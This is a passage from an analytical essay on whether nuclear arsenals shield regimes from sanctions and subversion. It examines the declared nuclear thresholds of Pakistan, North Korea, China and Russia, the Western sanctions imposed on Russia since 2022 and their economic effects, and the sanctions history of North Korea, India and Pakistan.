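Taken literally, the last two situations don't require an attack. The examples of economic strangling were a naval blockade and stopping the waters of the Indus, the river system that irrigates most of Pakistan's farmland. Both are far harsher than ordinary sanctions, and a blockade is usually an act of war. The report is much vaguer about how much subversion would prompt Pakistan to use nuclear weapons.

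Kidwai knew Pakistan's plans better than almost anyone, but the published words are two visitors' summary of what he said, and Pakistan's government never adopted them as policy. They appeared while India was massing troops on the border after the December 2001 attack on its parliament, when a Pakistani general had an obvious reason to make the thresholds sound low.

Pakistan's later conduct suggests that the two non-military thresholds are high. For years it has accused India of backing separatist insurgents in the Pakistani province of Balochistan, which India denies. Pakistan has not treated this alleged support as grounds for nuclear use. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus. Pakistan replied that stopping or diverting the water would be an act of war, and promised to answer with the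 "complete spectrum of national power". India lacks the dams to hold back much of the flow, so the suspension was a weak test of Pakistan's threshold.

The two countries fought the following month, and President Trump said afterwards that the United States had stopped a nuclear conflict. But according to the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (2026), Pakistani and Indian analysts found that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought that the other had.

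Kidwai's list may still limit what India does. Indian naval planners have to consider it when planning a blockade of Karachi, although an official paying an insurgent probably does not.

### North Korea

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law with five conditions for nuclear use. In paraphrase, they are:

1. An attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction is under way or judged to be near.
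2. A nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the state leadership or the nuclear command is under way or judged to be near.
3. A deadly military attack on important strategic targets is under way or judged to be near.
4. North Korea needs to stop a war from expanding or dragging on, or to take the initiative in it.
5. Some other catastrophic crisis threatens the state's existence and the people's safety, and leaves no choice but nuclear weapons.

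Another article of North Korea's nuclear law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system. Kim Jong Un has sole command of the weapons, so without this rule an enemy might hope to disarm the country by killing him.

This protects the ruler more explicitly than anything in the Russian texts, but only from a foreign attack. If Kim's own bodyguards arrested him, there might be no hostile forces to strike, and the officers responsible for launching the missiles might be part of the plot. A coup with a foreign sponsor is less clear-cut, because North Korea could call the sponsor's help an attack, though it would first have to identify the sponsor.

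Of the five conditions, the last could most easily cover subversion. It does not mention an attack, and Kim would surely call a popular uprising a catastrophic crisis for the state. But the condition also requires that nuclear weapons be the only possible response, and it's hard to see what they could do about a revolt in Pyongyang.

North Korean officials have used strong language about sanctions and propaganda. In December 2017 the foreign ministry called new UN sanctions an act of war, but the 2022 law on nuclear use does not mention sanctions. In August 2015, when South Korea resumed loudspeaker broadcasts across the border, the North gave it 48 hours to stop or face military action. Five days later, in a deal between the two sides, the South agreed to switch off the loudspeakers and the North expressed regret over landmines that had maimed two South Korean soldiers. North Korea had already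 tested three nuclear devices by then, but its artillery near the border was probably the more believable threat. The case suggests that a regime can sometimes negotiate an end to hostile propaganda by threatening force, without declaring that it would answer propaganda with nuclear weapons.

### China

Since its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. If it keeps that promise, it will not answer sanctions, riots, propaganda or even a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons.

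Few governments have worried about subversion for as long as China's. Chinese leaders use the phrase "peaceful evolution" for a supposed Western plan to end communist rule from within, through trade, culture and ideas. The fear goes back to speeches in the 1950s by the US secretary of state John Foster Dulles, which Mao Zedong circulated to colleagues. After the protests of 1989, Deng Xiaoping described peaceful evolution as a world war without gunsmoke. In 2013 the party warned officials, in a circular known as Document No. 9, against constitutional democracy, press freedom and other Western ideas. At a summit in Samarkand in 2022, Xi Jinping urged other governments to guard against foreign attempts to instigate colour revolutions.

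A ruling party can treat subversion as a threat to its survival and still publicly rule out a nuclear response. It relies instead on censors, police and control over the army.

China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first may not hold in an emergency. The Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1982, but East German files that came to light after 1990 included Warsaw Pact plans for early nuclear strikes. In its 2024 report on China's armed forces, the Pentagon judged that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival. That scenario explicitly involves a threat to the regime, but the threat comes from losing a war.

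### Do governments keep to their declarations?

Russia's war in Ukraine is the best recent test of whether a nuclear doctrine restrains the government that wrote it. Putin began the invasion by warning of unprecedented consequences for anyone who interfered, and three days later he ordered a higher state of nuclear readiness. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, argues that the international reaction quickly put Russia on the defensive. The UN General Assembly deplored the order, and Russian officials denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and pointed to their doctrine, which then required a threat to the state's existence. It was difficult to claim that Ukraine posed such a threat, since Russia could have ended the danger by withdrawing its troops.

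Pressure against nuclear threats grew through 2022. In June the members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons condemned all nuclear threats, explicit or implicit. In the autumn the leaders of China, India and Germany spoke publicly against nuclear use. In early November Russia said that its doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation", and later that month the G20 summit in Bali declared even the threat of nuclear use "inadmissible". Podvig concludes that nuclear weapons are essentially unusable.

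The Carnegie Endowment's paper dismisses most of the 135 "nuclear threats" that Voice of America counted between February 2022 and December 2024. It makes an exception for late September and early October 2022, when public and secret evidence indicated that Russia's nuclear doctrine had not kept its military leaders from preparing for the possible use of smaller nuclear weapons to stop Ukrainian advances.

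It is unclear whether diplomatic pressure stopped Russia from going further. CSIS's *Why Russia Is Changing Its Nuclear Doctrine Now* describes the international response as mixed, with many governments reluctant to criticise Russia in public. Another possible reason, mentioned in Búsqueda's *Las amenazas nucleares de Putin ya no surten efecto*, is that the United States is thought to have threatened to enter the war directly if Russia used nuclear weapons. The front also stabilised that winter, which made a nuclear strike less tempting.

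The 2024 revision partly supports Podvig, because a government that thought its doctrine meant nothing would be unlikely to rewrite it. But the revision also shows that Putin can remove an inconvenient constraint by decree.

A state that declares a nuclear threshold reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it is crossed, but does not commit itself to using them. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked the bombers that carry part of Russia's nuclear arsenal. According to the Búsqueda column, Russian doctrine allowed a nuclear response, but none came. Declarations are therefore a better guide to what will not bring a nuclear response than to what will.

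Russia continued to make threats in 2026. On 1 October, Putin warned a conference in Moscow that escalation could lead to a "fatal point of no return", according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026). Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) judges that Putin does not want a nuclear war but threatens one to bully and coerce.

Stulberg (2026), in *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats*, worries that Russia's battlefield setbacks and Ukrainian strikes deep inside the country may be making its nuclear threats more credible. Many Western observers had decided that Russia was bluffing, after it made well over a hundred threats without using nuclear weapons.

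In November Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and the West had already created situations in which Russia's doctrine would allow a nuclear strike. The grounds listed in Fakti's *Medvedev threatens nuclear weapons again* include attacks on Russian territory and large numbers of missiles or drones crossing the border. Medvedev is known for extreme threats, but even he was referring to armed attacks. *The Effectiveness of Russian Nuclear Signaling in the Ukraine War* (Reif 2026) identifies three purposes behind Russia's nuclear signals since 2022, none of which is getting sanctions lifted: to deter Western intervention, to limit outside support for Kyiv and to make Ukraine capitulate.

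### Why be vague?

Russia's 2024 policy makes uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use an official principle. Baranchik explains that uncertainty is attractive because it prevents a rival from calculating how to stay just below the threshold for nuclear use. No Russian document defines a threat to the state's existence as, say, the loss of 10% of its territory.

Suppose a rival is considering five steps of increasing pressure. It values each at 10 and counts a nuclear response as a loss of 10,000. If it knows that only the fifth step would trigger a nuclear response, it takes the first four. If it doesn't know where the threshold is and thinks each step carries a 0.2% risk of a nuclear response, the expected loss from each step is 20, so it takes none. Vagueness about the threshold has then deterred four steps that the regime would have tolerated.

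But if the rival puts the risk at 0.05%, its expected loss from each step is only 5, so it takes all five steps and crosses the line. Baranchik similarly warns that Russia's opponents may wrongly conclude that even serious escalation will bring no nuclear response.

Vague nuclear threats depend on rivals believing there is a small but real risk that they will be carried out. Repeated threats without action weaken that belief. *Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, describes Western governments gradually expanding military aid as their fear of escalation faded.

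Sanctions and propaganda are much further than tanks and missiles from any plausible threshold for nuclear use, so a rival sees little risk in using them from the outset. Some Russian experts accept this. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Debates on Dynamite*, by a researcher at a Moscow institute, applies Snyder's paradox to the war and concludes that nuclear threats cannot force the West to stop arming Ukraine. If they cannot stop the supply of weapons that kill Russian soldiers, they are even less likely to stop sanctions.

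## Did Russia's nuclear weapons limit the sanctions imposed after 2022?

Three days after invading Ukraine in full force, Putin complained about Western sanctions as he put Russia's nuclear forces on alert. Russia has since become the most sanctioned country in the world, so it is the best available test of whether a large nuclear arsenal can limit economic pressure.

### The main measures

The most drastic early measure was the freeze of Russia's central bank reserves. A central bank keeps foreign money to support its currency and pay for imports in a crisis, but institutions abroad hold much of it in accounts and bonds. Western governments forbade those institutions to carry out Russia's orders, so Russia could no longer use about $300 billion, nearly half of its reserves, though it still owned the money. About €210 billion of this is in the EU (Bahn, 2025, *How Russia strikes back at EU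 asset seizure plan*), most of it at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments.

Western governments also cut Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. A bank without SWIFT can still make foreign payments, but more slowly and at greater cost. The EU cut off seven banks in March 2022. Its transaction bans go further and forbid European firms to deal with a bank at all. By July 2026 these bans covered more than 100 banks, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026).

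Export controls bar companies from selling goods such as microchips and machine tools to Russia. Traders elsewhere often buy these goods and send them on to Russia, so the EU has begun to restrict sales to other countries too. In April 2026 it stopped exports of radios and computer-controlled machine tools to Kyrgyzstan for this reason (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens sanctions on Russia's 'shadow fleet,' energy trade loopholes*).

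The oil price cap, which the G7 and its partners introduced in December 2022, bars Western shippers and insurers from handling Russian crude sold above a set price, at first $60 a barrel. They wanted Russia to keep exporting but earn less, because losing its oil altogether would have raised prices worldwide. Russia responded by using a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with non-Western owners and insurers. The EU had sanctioned 632 such ships by April 2026, according to Anews' *EU adopts new sanctions package against Russia, targets energy, finance, defense sectors* (2026), and added 41 more in July.

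In October 2025 the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil producers. Foreign companies that deal with the two firms also risk losing access to American banks, shippers and insurers, as ČT24's *Americká vláda pozastavuje část sankcí proti ruskému Lukoilu* explains. Major buyers of Russian oil scrambled to find other suppliers, according to Daily Sabah's *US suspends some sanctions on Russian oil giant Lukoil* (2025).

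The EU adopts most of its measures in numbered packages, which need the consent of all 27 members. The 21st, in July 2026, added 218 people and organisations to its sanctions list, the most since the war began. On 16 November the EU listed another 12 people and 101 organisations, including nearly 50 banks and financial institutions. A week later the Commission proposed a 22nd package, which the member states have yet to agree to. Its main elements include bans on about 60 more banks, on tankers insured in Russia and on Russian teams competing under their flag (Report.az, *EU proposes 22nd sanctions package targeting Russian banks and energy*, 2026).

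### The alert of 27 February 2022

On 26 February 2022 Western governments announced that they would remove some Russian banks from SWIFT and stop Russia's central bank from using its reserves. The next day, in a televised meeting with the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, Putin ordered Russia's deterrence forces onto special alert. According to Interfax's *Putin orders putting deterrence forces on special alert*, he said he did so because "top officials of leading NATO countries make aggressive statements about our country". He also complained of unfriendly economic actions, by which he meant "illegitimate sanctions, of which everyone is well aware".

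It is unclear how much the sanctions influenced the order. In Interfax's version, the statements are the reason and the sanctions are a further grievance, while *Ukraine conflict*, by Fiorenza, Roque and Wasserbly, presents both as reasons. The next day the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, blamed talk of possible clashes between NATO and Russia, and singled out the British foreign secretary, Liz Truss. Germany had also just agreed to send weapons to Ukraine. Sanctions were part of the public justification, but probably not the main part.

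The alert was modest. Interfax's *Strategic Missile Forces, Northern, Pacific fleets, long-range aviation put on high alert* (2022) reports that duty shifts at command posts went onto enhanced duty. American officials saw no reason to raise their own forces' alert level.

According to DW's *Putin puts nuclear 'deterrence' forces on alert* (2022), Western leaders had agreed on the new sanctions before Putin ordered the alert, so the useful evidence is what they did afterwards. The United States and the EU went ahead, banning dealings with Russia's central bank on 28 February, and on 2 March the EU named the banks that would lose access to SWIFT. The United States banned Russian oil on 8 March. The EU banned Russian coal in April and most seaborne oil in June.

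In response to the alert, the Pentagon postponed a routine test of an intercontinental missile on 2 March so that Russia would not misread it, and a month later it cancelled the test. The US government changed its nuclear behaviour to reduce the danger while adding sanctions.

Western governments also imposed new sanctions when the nuclear danger seemed greatest. On 6 October 2022, during the weeks when Russian commanders were reportedly preparing for possible nuclear use, President Biden told donors that the risk of "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. The EU adopted its eighth sanctions package the same day, including the legal basis for the oil price cap. The United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil on 22 October 2025, the day Putin oversaw an exercise of Russia's nuclear forces.

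### What did limit the sanctions?

Governments could have imposed these measures and still held back harsher ones. The gaps in the sanctions suggest what limited them. In 2022 the EU spared pipeline gas, liquefied gas, fuel for Russian-built reactors, and Gazprombank, which handled payments for gas. Russia had supplied about 40% of the EU's imported gas before the war, so energy dependence explains these exceptions much better than fear of a nuclear response does. Governments with that fear would probably have spared whatever was most likely to enrage the Kremlin, but they began with the central bank's reserves and Putin's personal assets.

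The United States has loosened sanctions on Russia when fuel has become expensive. In March 2026, after the war against Iran disrupted oil shipments, the US Treasury let Indian refiners buy Russian oil already at sea. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called this a "deliberately short-term" measure, according to The Whistler's *U.S. Approves Sale Of Russian Oil To India* (2026). In April Bessent said Washington would not renew its waivers for Russian oil. Two days later it issued another, The New Indian Express' *US extends waiver allowing sale of Russian oil already at sea* (2026) reported.

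The clearest case came that autumn. In September Trump signed a law that directed him to impose tariffs of up to 100% on the biggest buyers of Russian oil and gas. American diesel reached a record $6.52 a gallon the same month. On 9 October, less than four weeks before the midterm elections, Trump announced a deal to get diesel from Russia. He said lower prices for Americans were "my Greatest Priority", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. to get diesel from Russia, relaxing pressure on Moscow* (2026). Later in October he waived those tariffs and the law's sanctions on Russian leaders and top banks, according to MLex's *US hits the brakes on Russia sanctions law, waiving tariffs, enforcement*. Fitzgerald's *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027* (2026) reports that the Treasury also extended a waiver for Lukoil into 2027.

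Diplomacy is harder to separate from nuclear fear. In December 2025 the Treasury extended a licence that let Lukoil's petrol stations outside Russia stay open. It said this was to protect consumers, but the extension came in the same week that American negotiators met Putin in Moscow. Trump plainly wanted a peace deal, and in February 2025 he had accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, of "gambling with World War Three". Russia's weapons may have had some influence if fear of a world war was one reason Trump wanted a deal, and if wanting a deal was one reason for extending the licence. Both are guesses, and Trump had imposed the sanctions on Lukoil to push Moscow towards a settlement.

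In the EU, individual members have delayed or weakened several packages for reasons that have little to do with nuclear weapons:

- Austria, Hungary and Slovakia held up the 19th package for weeks, according to Euro2day's *Νέο πακέτο ευρω-κυρώσεων κατά της Μόσχας* (2025). Austria wanted compensation for one of its banks, which had lost money in a Russian court.
- Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, helped to delay the 20th until a new government in Budapest dropped the objections.
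- The 21st lost a proposed ban on Russian cod and pollock and spared the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, according to Agence Europe's *EU adopts a 21st package of sanctions far less ambitious than expected*. Greece won an exemption for shipping liquefied gas, which a diplomat quoted by Chronicle.lu (2026) described as "solidarity with Greece".

It is hard to believe that anyone protected cod for fear of nuclear war.

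Officials talked openly about escalation when they discussed weapons for Ukraine, so it would be odd for them to hide the same fear when they discussed sanctions on banks. They might still have talked about petrol prices while privately fearing Russia. Most of the internal records from 2022 remain secret, and they could change the picture.

### The frozen reserves

If nuclear weapons stopped any sanction, it was most likely the plan to use Russia's frozen reserves. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed lending Ukraine €90 billion over two years against these reserves. Ukraine would have repaid the loan only if Russia paid reparations.

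Russian officials reacted with threats of war. Dmitry Medvedev said that Russia might treat the plan as "tantamount to a casus belli", a justification for war (The Star, *Russia's Medvedev says EU seizure of frozen assets could be tantamount to*, 2025). An unnamed official called it "tantamount to a declaration of war" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). Later that month EU leaders dropped the plan and agreed to borrow the €90 billion jointly. In October 2026 the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, was still "certain" that the Commission would not return to the idea (The Brussels Times, *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate*, 2026).

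Russia's threat may not have been what made the EU give up the plan, because Belgium, the main opponent, had strong legal and financial reasons of its own. Russia could have held Belgium liable for a sum equal to a third of Belgium's annual GDP. An investment treaty that Belgium and Luxembourg signed with the Soviet Union in 1989 is still in force, and Belgium demanded guarantees from other EU members that would hold even if a court later annulled the loan, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Moszkva támad, Belgium pánikol* (2025). De Wever also warned that other countries might withdraw their reserves from Europe, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium attempts to dissuade EU from loaning frozen Russian assets to Ukraine*. Belgium had raised most of these objections well before Medvedev spoke.

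De Wever did make one nuclear argument. In an interview quoted by the Kyiv Post, the prime minister said that a Russian defeat was not even desirable if it meant "instability in a country with nuclear weapons". This is a fear of what might happen to the arsenal if Russia fell apart, rather than a fear that Putin would launch missiles over a loan. It could still protect a regime, because a government that fears the collapse of a nuclear-armed state has a reason not to push its rulers too hard.

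De Wever's other remarks suggest that retaliation weighed more. He said in EMPR's *Russia Warns Belgium It Will "Forever" Feel Consequences of Frozen Asset Seizures* that Moscow had made it clear that Belgium and its prime minister would feel the consequences "forever". But Russia has many ways to retaliate, and its first move was a lawsuit against Euroclear in Moscow.

The threats also failed to get the money back. About a week after Medvedev's warning, 25 of the 27 EU members supported keeping the reserves frozen indefinitely. At most, the threats helped stop the EU from going beyond a freeze.

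### The contrast with weapons for Ukraine

The same governments limited the weapons they sent to Ukraine and openly said this was to avoid escalation. In March 2022 Poland offered to give its MiG-29 fighter jets to the United States to pass on to Ukraine. The Pentagon refused, and its spokesman said US intelligence agencies thought Russia might see the transfer as escalatory, which would make a clash with NATO more likely. In April the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, defended caution over heavy weapons by saying that there must not be a nuclear war.

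In July 2022 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States would not send Ukraine ATACMS, a missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres, partly to avoid heading "towards a third world war". The United States did send launchers that could have fired the missile, but the Wall Street Journal later reported that the Pentagon had secretly altered them to prevent this. Ukraine received its first ATACMS in 2023, but Biden did not allow it to fire them into Russia until November 2024.

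In autumn 2022 the Biden administration was withholding ATACMS missiles from Ukraine, partly for fear of a world war, while pressing its allies to adopt a price cap on Russian oil. The United States also had few of the missiles to spare, and some officials worried about a conventional war with Russia that might turn nuclear later. The contrast with sanctions is still striking, because the same governments were dealing with the same opponent in the same months.

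The most likely explanation is that a price cap could not set off a nuclear war by accident, whereas a long-range missile could, for instance by hitting a radar that Russia needs to detect a nuclear attack.

Russia's nuclear weapons may even have led to heavier sanctions. On 26 February 2022 Biden said the two options were to start a third world war by fighting Russia or to punish it for breaking international law. Governments that wanted to respond to the invasion but had ruled out fighting had few strong measures available besides sanctions. If Russia had lacked nuclear weapons, some might have considered an air campaign and relied less on sanctions.

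### What has happened to Russia's economy?

In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected Russia's economy to shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by less than 2%, then grew by roughly 4% a year in 2023 and 2024 as the government spent heavily on the war. Growth has since almost stopped. The table gives the position in late 2026. The first three rows are central bank figures from Kommersant's *Заседание совета директоров ЦБ России* (2026). The deficit figure is from Denar's *Дефицитот во рускиот буџет продолжува да расте* (2026), the oil and gas figure is from Kommersant's *Нефтегазовые доходы бюджета в ноябре резко выросли* (2026), and the last row is from the European Commission.

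| Measure | Latest position |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | 0.5–1% forecast for 2026 |
| Inflation | 6.8% in mid-October, 7.1–7.6% expected at year-end |
| Central bank interest rate | 14% |
| Federal deficit | 5.23 trillion roubles in January–October, with 7.3 trillion (3.2% of GDP) forecast for the year |
| Oil and gas revenue | 7.21 trillion roubles in January–November, down 10% on a year earlier |
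| Liquid part of the reserve fund | More than two-thirds spent since the war began (July) |

Russia's economy is under strain but not collapsing. Its reserve fund has begun to recover a little, because high oil prices have allowed the finance ministry to resume buying yuan for it, at 8 billion roubles a day from 7 December.

Sanctions are only one cause of the strain, and war spending is probably the largest cause of the deficit. In the first ten months of 2026, federal spending rose by 13.4%, or about 4.5 trillion roubles, while oil and gas revenue fell by about 1.1 trillion. If oil and gas revenue had held steady, the deficit would still have been about 4.2 trillion. Not all the extra spending went to the war, but the government plans to spend 50 trillion roubles on the war over the next three years. Heavy state spending also pushes up prices, which is why the central bank has kept interest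 rates so high. High rates discourage investment. *Holding tight* (Trickett, 2026) reports that investment fell by 9.9% in the first half of 2026, the largest fall since 2016.

Oil prices explain much of the change in oil and gas revenue. This revenue fell by 24% to 8.48 trillion roubles in 2025, according to SANA's *ارتفاع إيرادات روسيا من النفط والغاز 45 بالمئة خلال تشرين الثاني الماضي* (2026). Kommersant's *Нефтегазовые доходы не дотянули до базы* (2025) attributes the fall to lower world prices, a strong rouble, and the discount that sanctions force on Urals, Russia's main grade of crude. Of these, only the discount is an effect of sanctions. The US listing of Rosneft and Lukoil can have contributed little to the fall, because it took full effect only in late November.

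Then the war against Iran roughly doubled the price of Urals, from about $45 a barrel in February 2026 to more than $92 at the end of September. Even so, Russia's oil and gas revenue for the first nine months was 17% lower than a year earlier. The Insider's *Russia's oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026* (2026) attributes this to a stronger rouble and to Ukrainian attacks on refineries and ports, which reduced production and exports. Russia pumped 5.6% less oil in August than in January. Kommersant instead blames low prices in January and February. Both can be right, since the low prices reduced the total and the attacks kept Russia from making up the loss sooner.

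The Urals price used to calculate November's taxes was 89% higher than a year earlier, but revenue rose by only 45%, to 769 billion roubles. If revenue had risen in line with the price, it would have been roughly 235 billion higher, at about 1,000 billion. The shortfall reflects lower output and subsidies to keep fuel cheap at home, among other things. This estimate is rough because Russian oil taxes don't rise exactly in proportion to the price. The finance ministry now expects revenue of 7.58 trillion roubles for the whole year, about 11% less than in 2025, although Kommersant expects slightly more.

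The cost of sanctions alone is very uncertain. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, puts it at €1 trillion to €1.3 trillion so far, according to The Brussels Times' *EU escalates sanctions on Russia as oil shipping, drone makers, propaganda targeted*, but she has an obvious interest in a high estimate. The Commission's trade figures are more solid. EU payments to Russia for energy were 85% lower in 2025 than in 2021, and EU exports to Russia were 66% lower. But these figures measure lost trade with Europe, much of which Russia has replaced by trading with China and India.

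Sanctions and military attacks also reinforce each other, so no simple division of the damage between them can be exact. Defence24's *EU's 22nd sanctions proposal targets former soldiers, banks and sports* explains that refineries damaged by Ukrainian drones are harder to repair without Western parts, and that the proposed 22nd package would forbid European companies to help with repairs.

### Has the pressure weakened the regime's hold?

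Putin's approval rating rose after the sanctions began, from 71% in February 2022 to 83% in March, according to the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster. This suggests that the sanctions did not quickly turn the public against the government. It does not show that they made Putin more popular, because people often rally round a leader at the start of a war.

Wartime polls in Russia are hard to trust. Since March 2022 people have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the army, so some will hide their views and others will refuse to answer. In April 2022 Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub tested whether people were hiding their views. They gave people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal a view on any single one. Only some of the lists included a statement of support for the war. Comparing the average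 answers for lists with and without it put support at 53%, against 68% when people were asked directly. Other researchers have warned that this method can make support look lower than it is. Support for the war is also not the same as support for Putin, and neither shows what people would do if the regime looked weak.

Protest has been small and has had little to do with sanctions. The monitoring group OVD-Info counted roughly 15,000 detentions at anti-war protests in the first month of the war. The next large wave followed the call-up of reservists in September 2022. Fear of being sent to the front seems to have led more people to protest than higher prices did. Arrests, exile and tighter internet controls have since made protest much harder to organise.

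The Russian elite has mostly stayed loyal. A few prominent people broke with the Kremlin, including the banker Oleg Tinkov, who denounced the war in April 2022. He soon had to sell a stake in the bank he founded, by his own account for a small fraction of its value. The one armed challenge, the Wagner mutiny of June 2023, began as a quarrel over how to run the war. Sanctions may have tied rich Russians more closely to the regime, because they can no longer easily move their money or families to the West. The state has also seized private companies worth several trillion roubles since 2022, which punishes disloyalty and gives the Kremlin property to hand out.

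Sanctions can still change what individuals do. Kenyon reports that Tatyana Kim, the head of the online retailer Wildberries, resigned within days of the EU sanctioning her in November 2026. But she gave up a post that had become a risk to the company, which is very different from turning against Putin.

The most worrying sign for the regime may be its shortage of police. The interior minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, said in spring 2026 that the ministry was 212,000 people short, and in the autumn he called the resulting problem "very serious" and asked parliament for help. He blamed low pay, poor housing and heavy workloads. The war is the main cause, because the army and the arms factories compete for the same men, although sanctions make it harder to pay for both the war and the police. The shortage doesn't show that the remaining officers are disloyal, and the regime has other forces,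 such as the National Guard, to suppress unrest.

### Failure or slow pressure?

Sanctions have arguably failed politically. After nearly five years, Putin is still in power and still fighting, and the elite has more reason than before to stay close to the Kremlin. Police, oil money and trade with China seem enough to explain this. Nuclear weapons could have helped Putin indirectly, by convincing would-be rebels that no foreign army would come to their aid. But there is little testimony from Russian officials or officers that this is why they stayed loyal, and most would not have expected a foreign army anyway.

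The other reading is that sanctions work slowly. Russia began the war with a full reserve fund and low public debt, and has used up much of that cushion. Investment is falling, and when the oil price doubled in 2026, revenue only partly recovered. A regime can look secure until it has to choose between paying soldiers and paying police. Supporters of this view can also fairly point out that Western governments never applied the sanctions at full strength. But the EU and the United States weakened them mostly to protect their own consumers and companies, and may well do so again.

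If sanctions do work slowly, Russia's nuclear weapons have probably helped the regime more by limiting arms for Ukraine than by limiting the sanctions. Ukraine's allies refused for more than two years to let it fire their long-range missiles deep into Russia, and the later attacks that have done so much damage to Russia's oil income came largely from drones Ukraine built itself. Without that restraint, some of the damage might have come sooner, when Russia was still adjusting to the shock of the first sanctions.

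## Do sanctions work differently on nuclear and non-nuclear states?

Russia's regime might have survived sanctions even without nuclear weapons, so comparing nuclear-armed and non-nuclear regimes under sanctions is a better way to find out what the weapons add.

### North Korea

North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and within a week the UN Security Council banned the sale of heavy weapons, missile parts and luxury goods to the country. By the end of 2017 the council had unanimously adopted nine resolutions restricting North Korea, according to *Sanctions Regime on North Korea Weakens Further* (2024), from the Polish research institute PISM. The early resolutions mostly targeted the weapons programme, but those of 2016 and 2017 restricted the whole economy. They banned exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, capped imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a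 year, and required every country to send North Korean workers home by December 2019.

North Korea's nuclear weapons prompted the sanctions against it rather than deterring them. The harshest came in 2017, the year it tested its first missiles able to reach the American mainland and what it called a hydrogen bomb.

China and Russia limited the scale of UN sanctions on North Korea. In September 2017 the United States asked the Security Council for a complete oil embargo, then settled for a cap to win their votes. China fears that a North Korean collapse would send refugees across its border and bring American troops up to it. The risk of losing track of North Korea's nuclear weapons must add to that fear, but China went to war to save the regime in 1950, decades before it built them.

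The sanctions hurt North Korea for a while. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's exports fell by 86% in 2018 and that its economy shrank by about 4%. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex if the United States lifted most of the economic sanctions of the previous three years. Trump refused. The nuclear programme had given Kim something to trade, but he would not have faced these sanctions without it.

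Enforcement then collapsed. Russia had once voted for what CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) describes as the most robust sanctions in history, but in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of eight experts that had investigated violations since 2009. China abstained. North Korea was by then supplying Russia with ballistic missiles to fire at Ukraine, which the sanctions forbid, so Russia had a strong interest in getting rid of the investigators. The sanctions are still legally binding, according to Davenport's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (2024).

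Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, now monitor the sanctions themselves. Their latest report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad, mostly in China and Russia, seven years after the deadline for sending them home. The workers earned the regime $450 million to $800 million in 2025, and it confiscates 80–90% of their wages. The wide ranges show how uncertain these estimates are. Some of the workers build military drones in Russian factories, and Russia disguises others as students. Banned coal exports have also recovered, through shipping networks in China and Russia, according to a human rights group cited in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026).

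Russia seems to have helped North Korea in exchange for shells, missiles and later soldiers. A non-nuclear regime with a large stock of artillery ammunition could have made the same bargain.

The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reported that in October 2026 North Korea's foreign ministry said sanctions would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state. Twenty years of sanctions have not made the country give up its weapons. It is much harder to argue that the weapons kept the Kim family in power, because the regime survived its worst economic crisis years before its first nuclear test. That crisis was the famine of the 1990s, which killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

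### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A 1994 American law required the president to punish them, so the United States ended most aid, arms sales and government credit, barred American banks from lending to the two governments, and opposed loans to them from international lenders. Japan, the largest donor to both, froze new aid. The Security Council condemned the tests but imposed no sanctions.

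The United States began easing its 1998 sanctions on India and Pakistan within two months. Congress revised the law because it would have blocked American farm and other business contracts, according to Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* (2014). That autumn Congress also let the president waive most of the other penalties, and Clinton soon did, after both countries had promised to stop testing. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions eleven days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

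Pakistan's nuclear weapons may have helped it at one point. Its foreign reserves had nearly run out by late 1998, and the Clinton administration, fearing a default, stopped opposing an International Monetary Fund loan. Officials had more reason to worry about bankruptcy in a country with nuclear weapons than in one without, much as Belgium's prime minister later worried about instability in Russia. Wheat sales and the war in Afghanistan explain the rest of the sanctions relief well enough.

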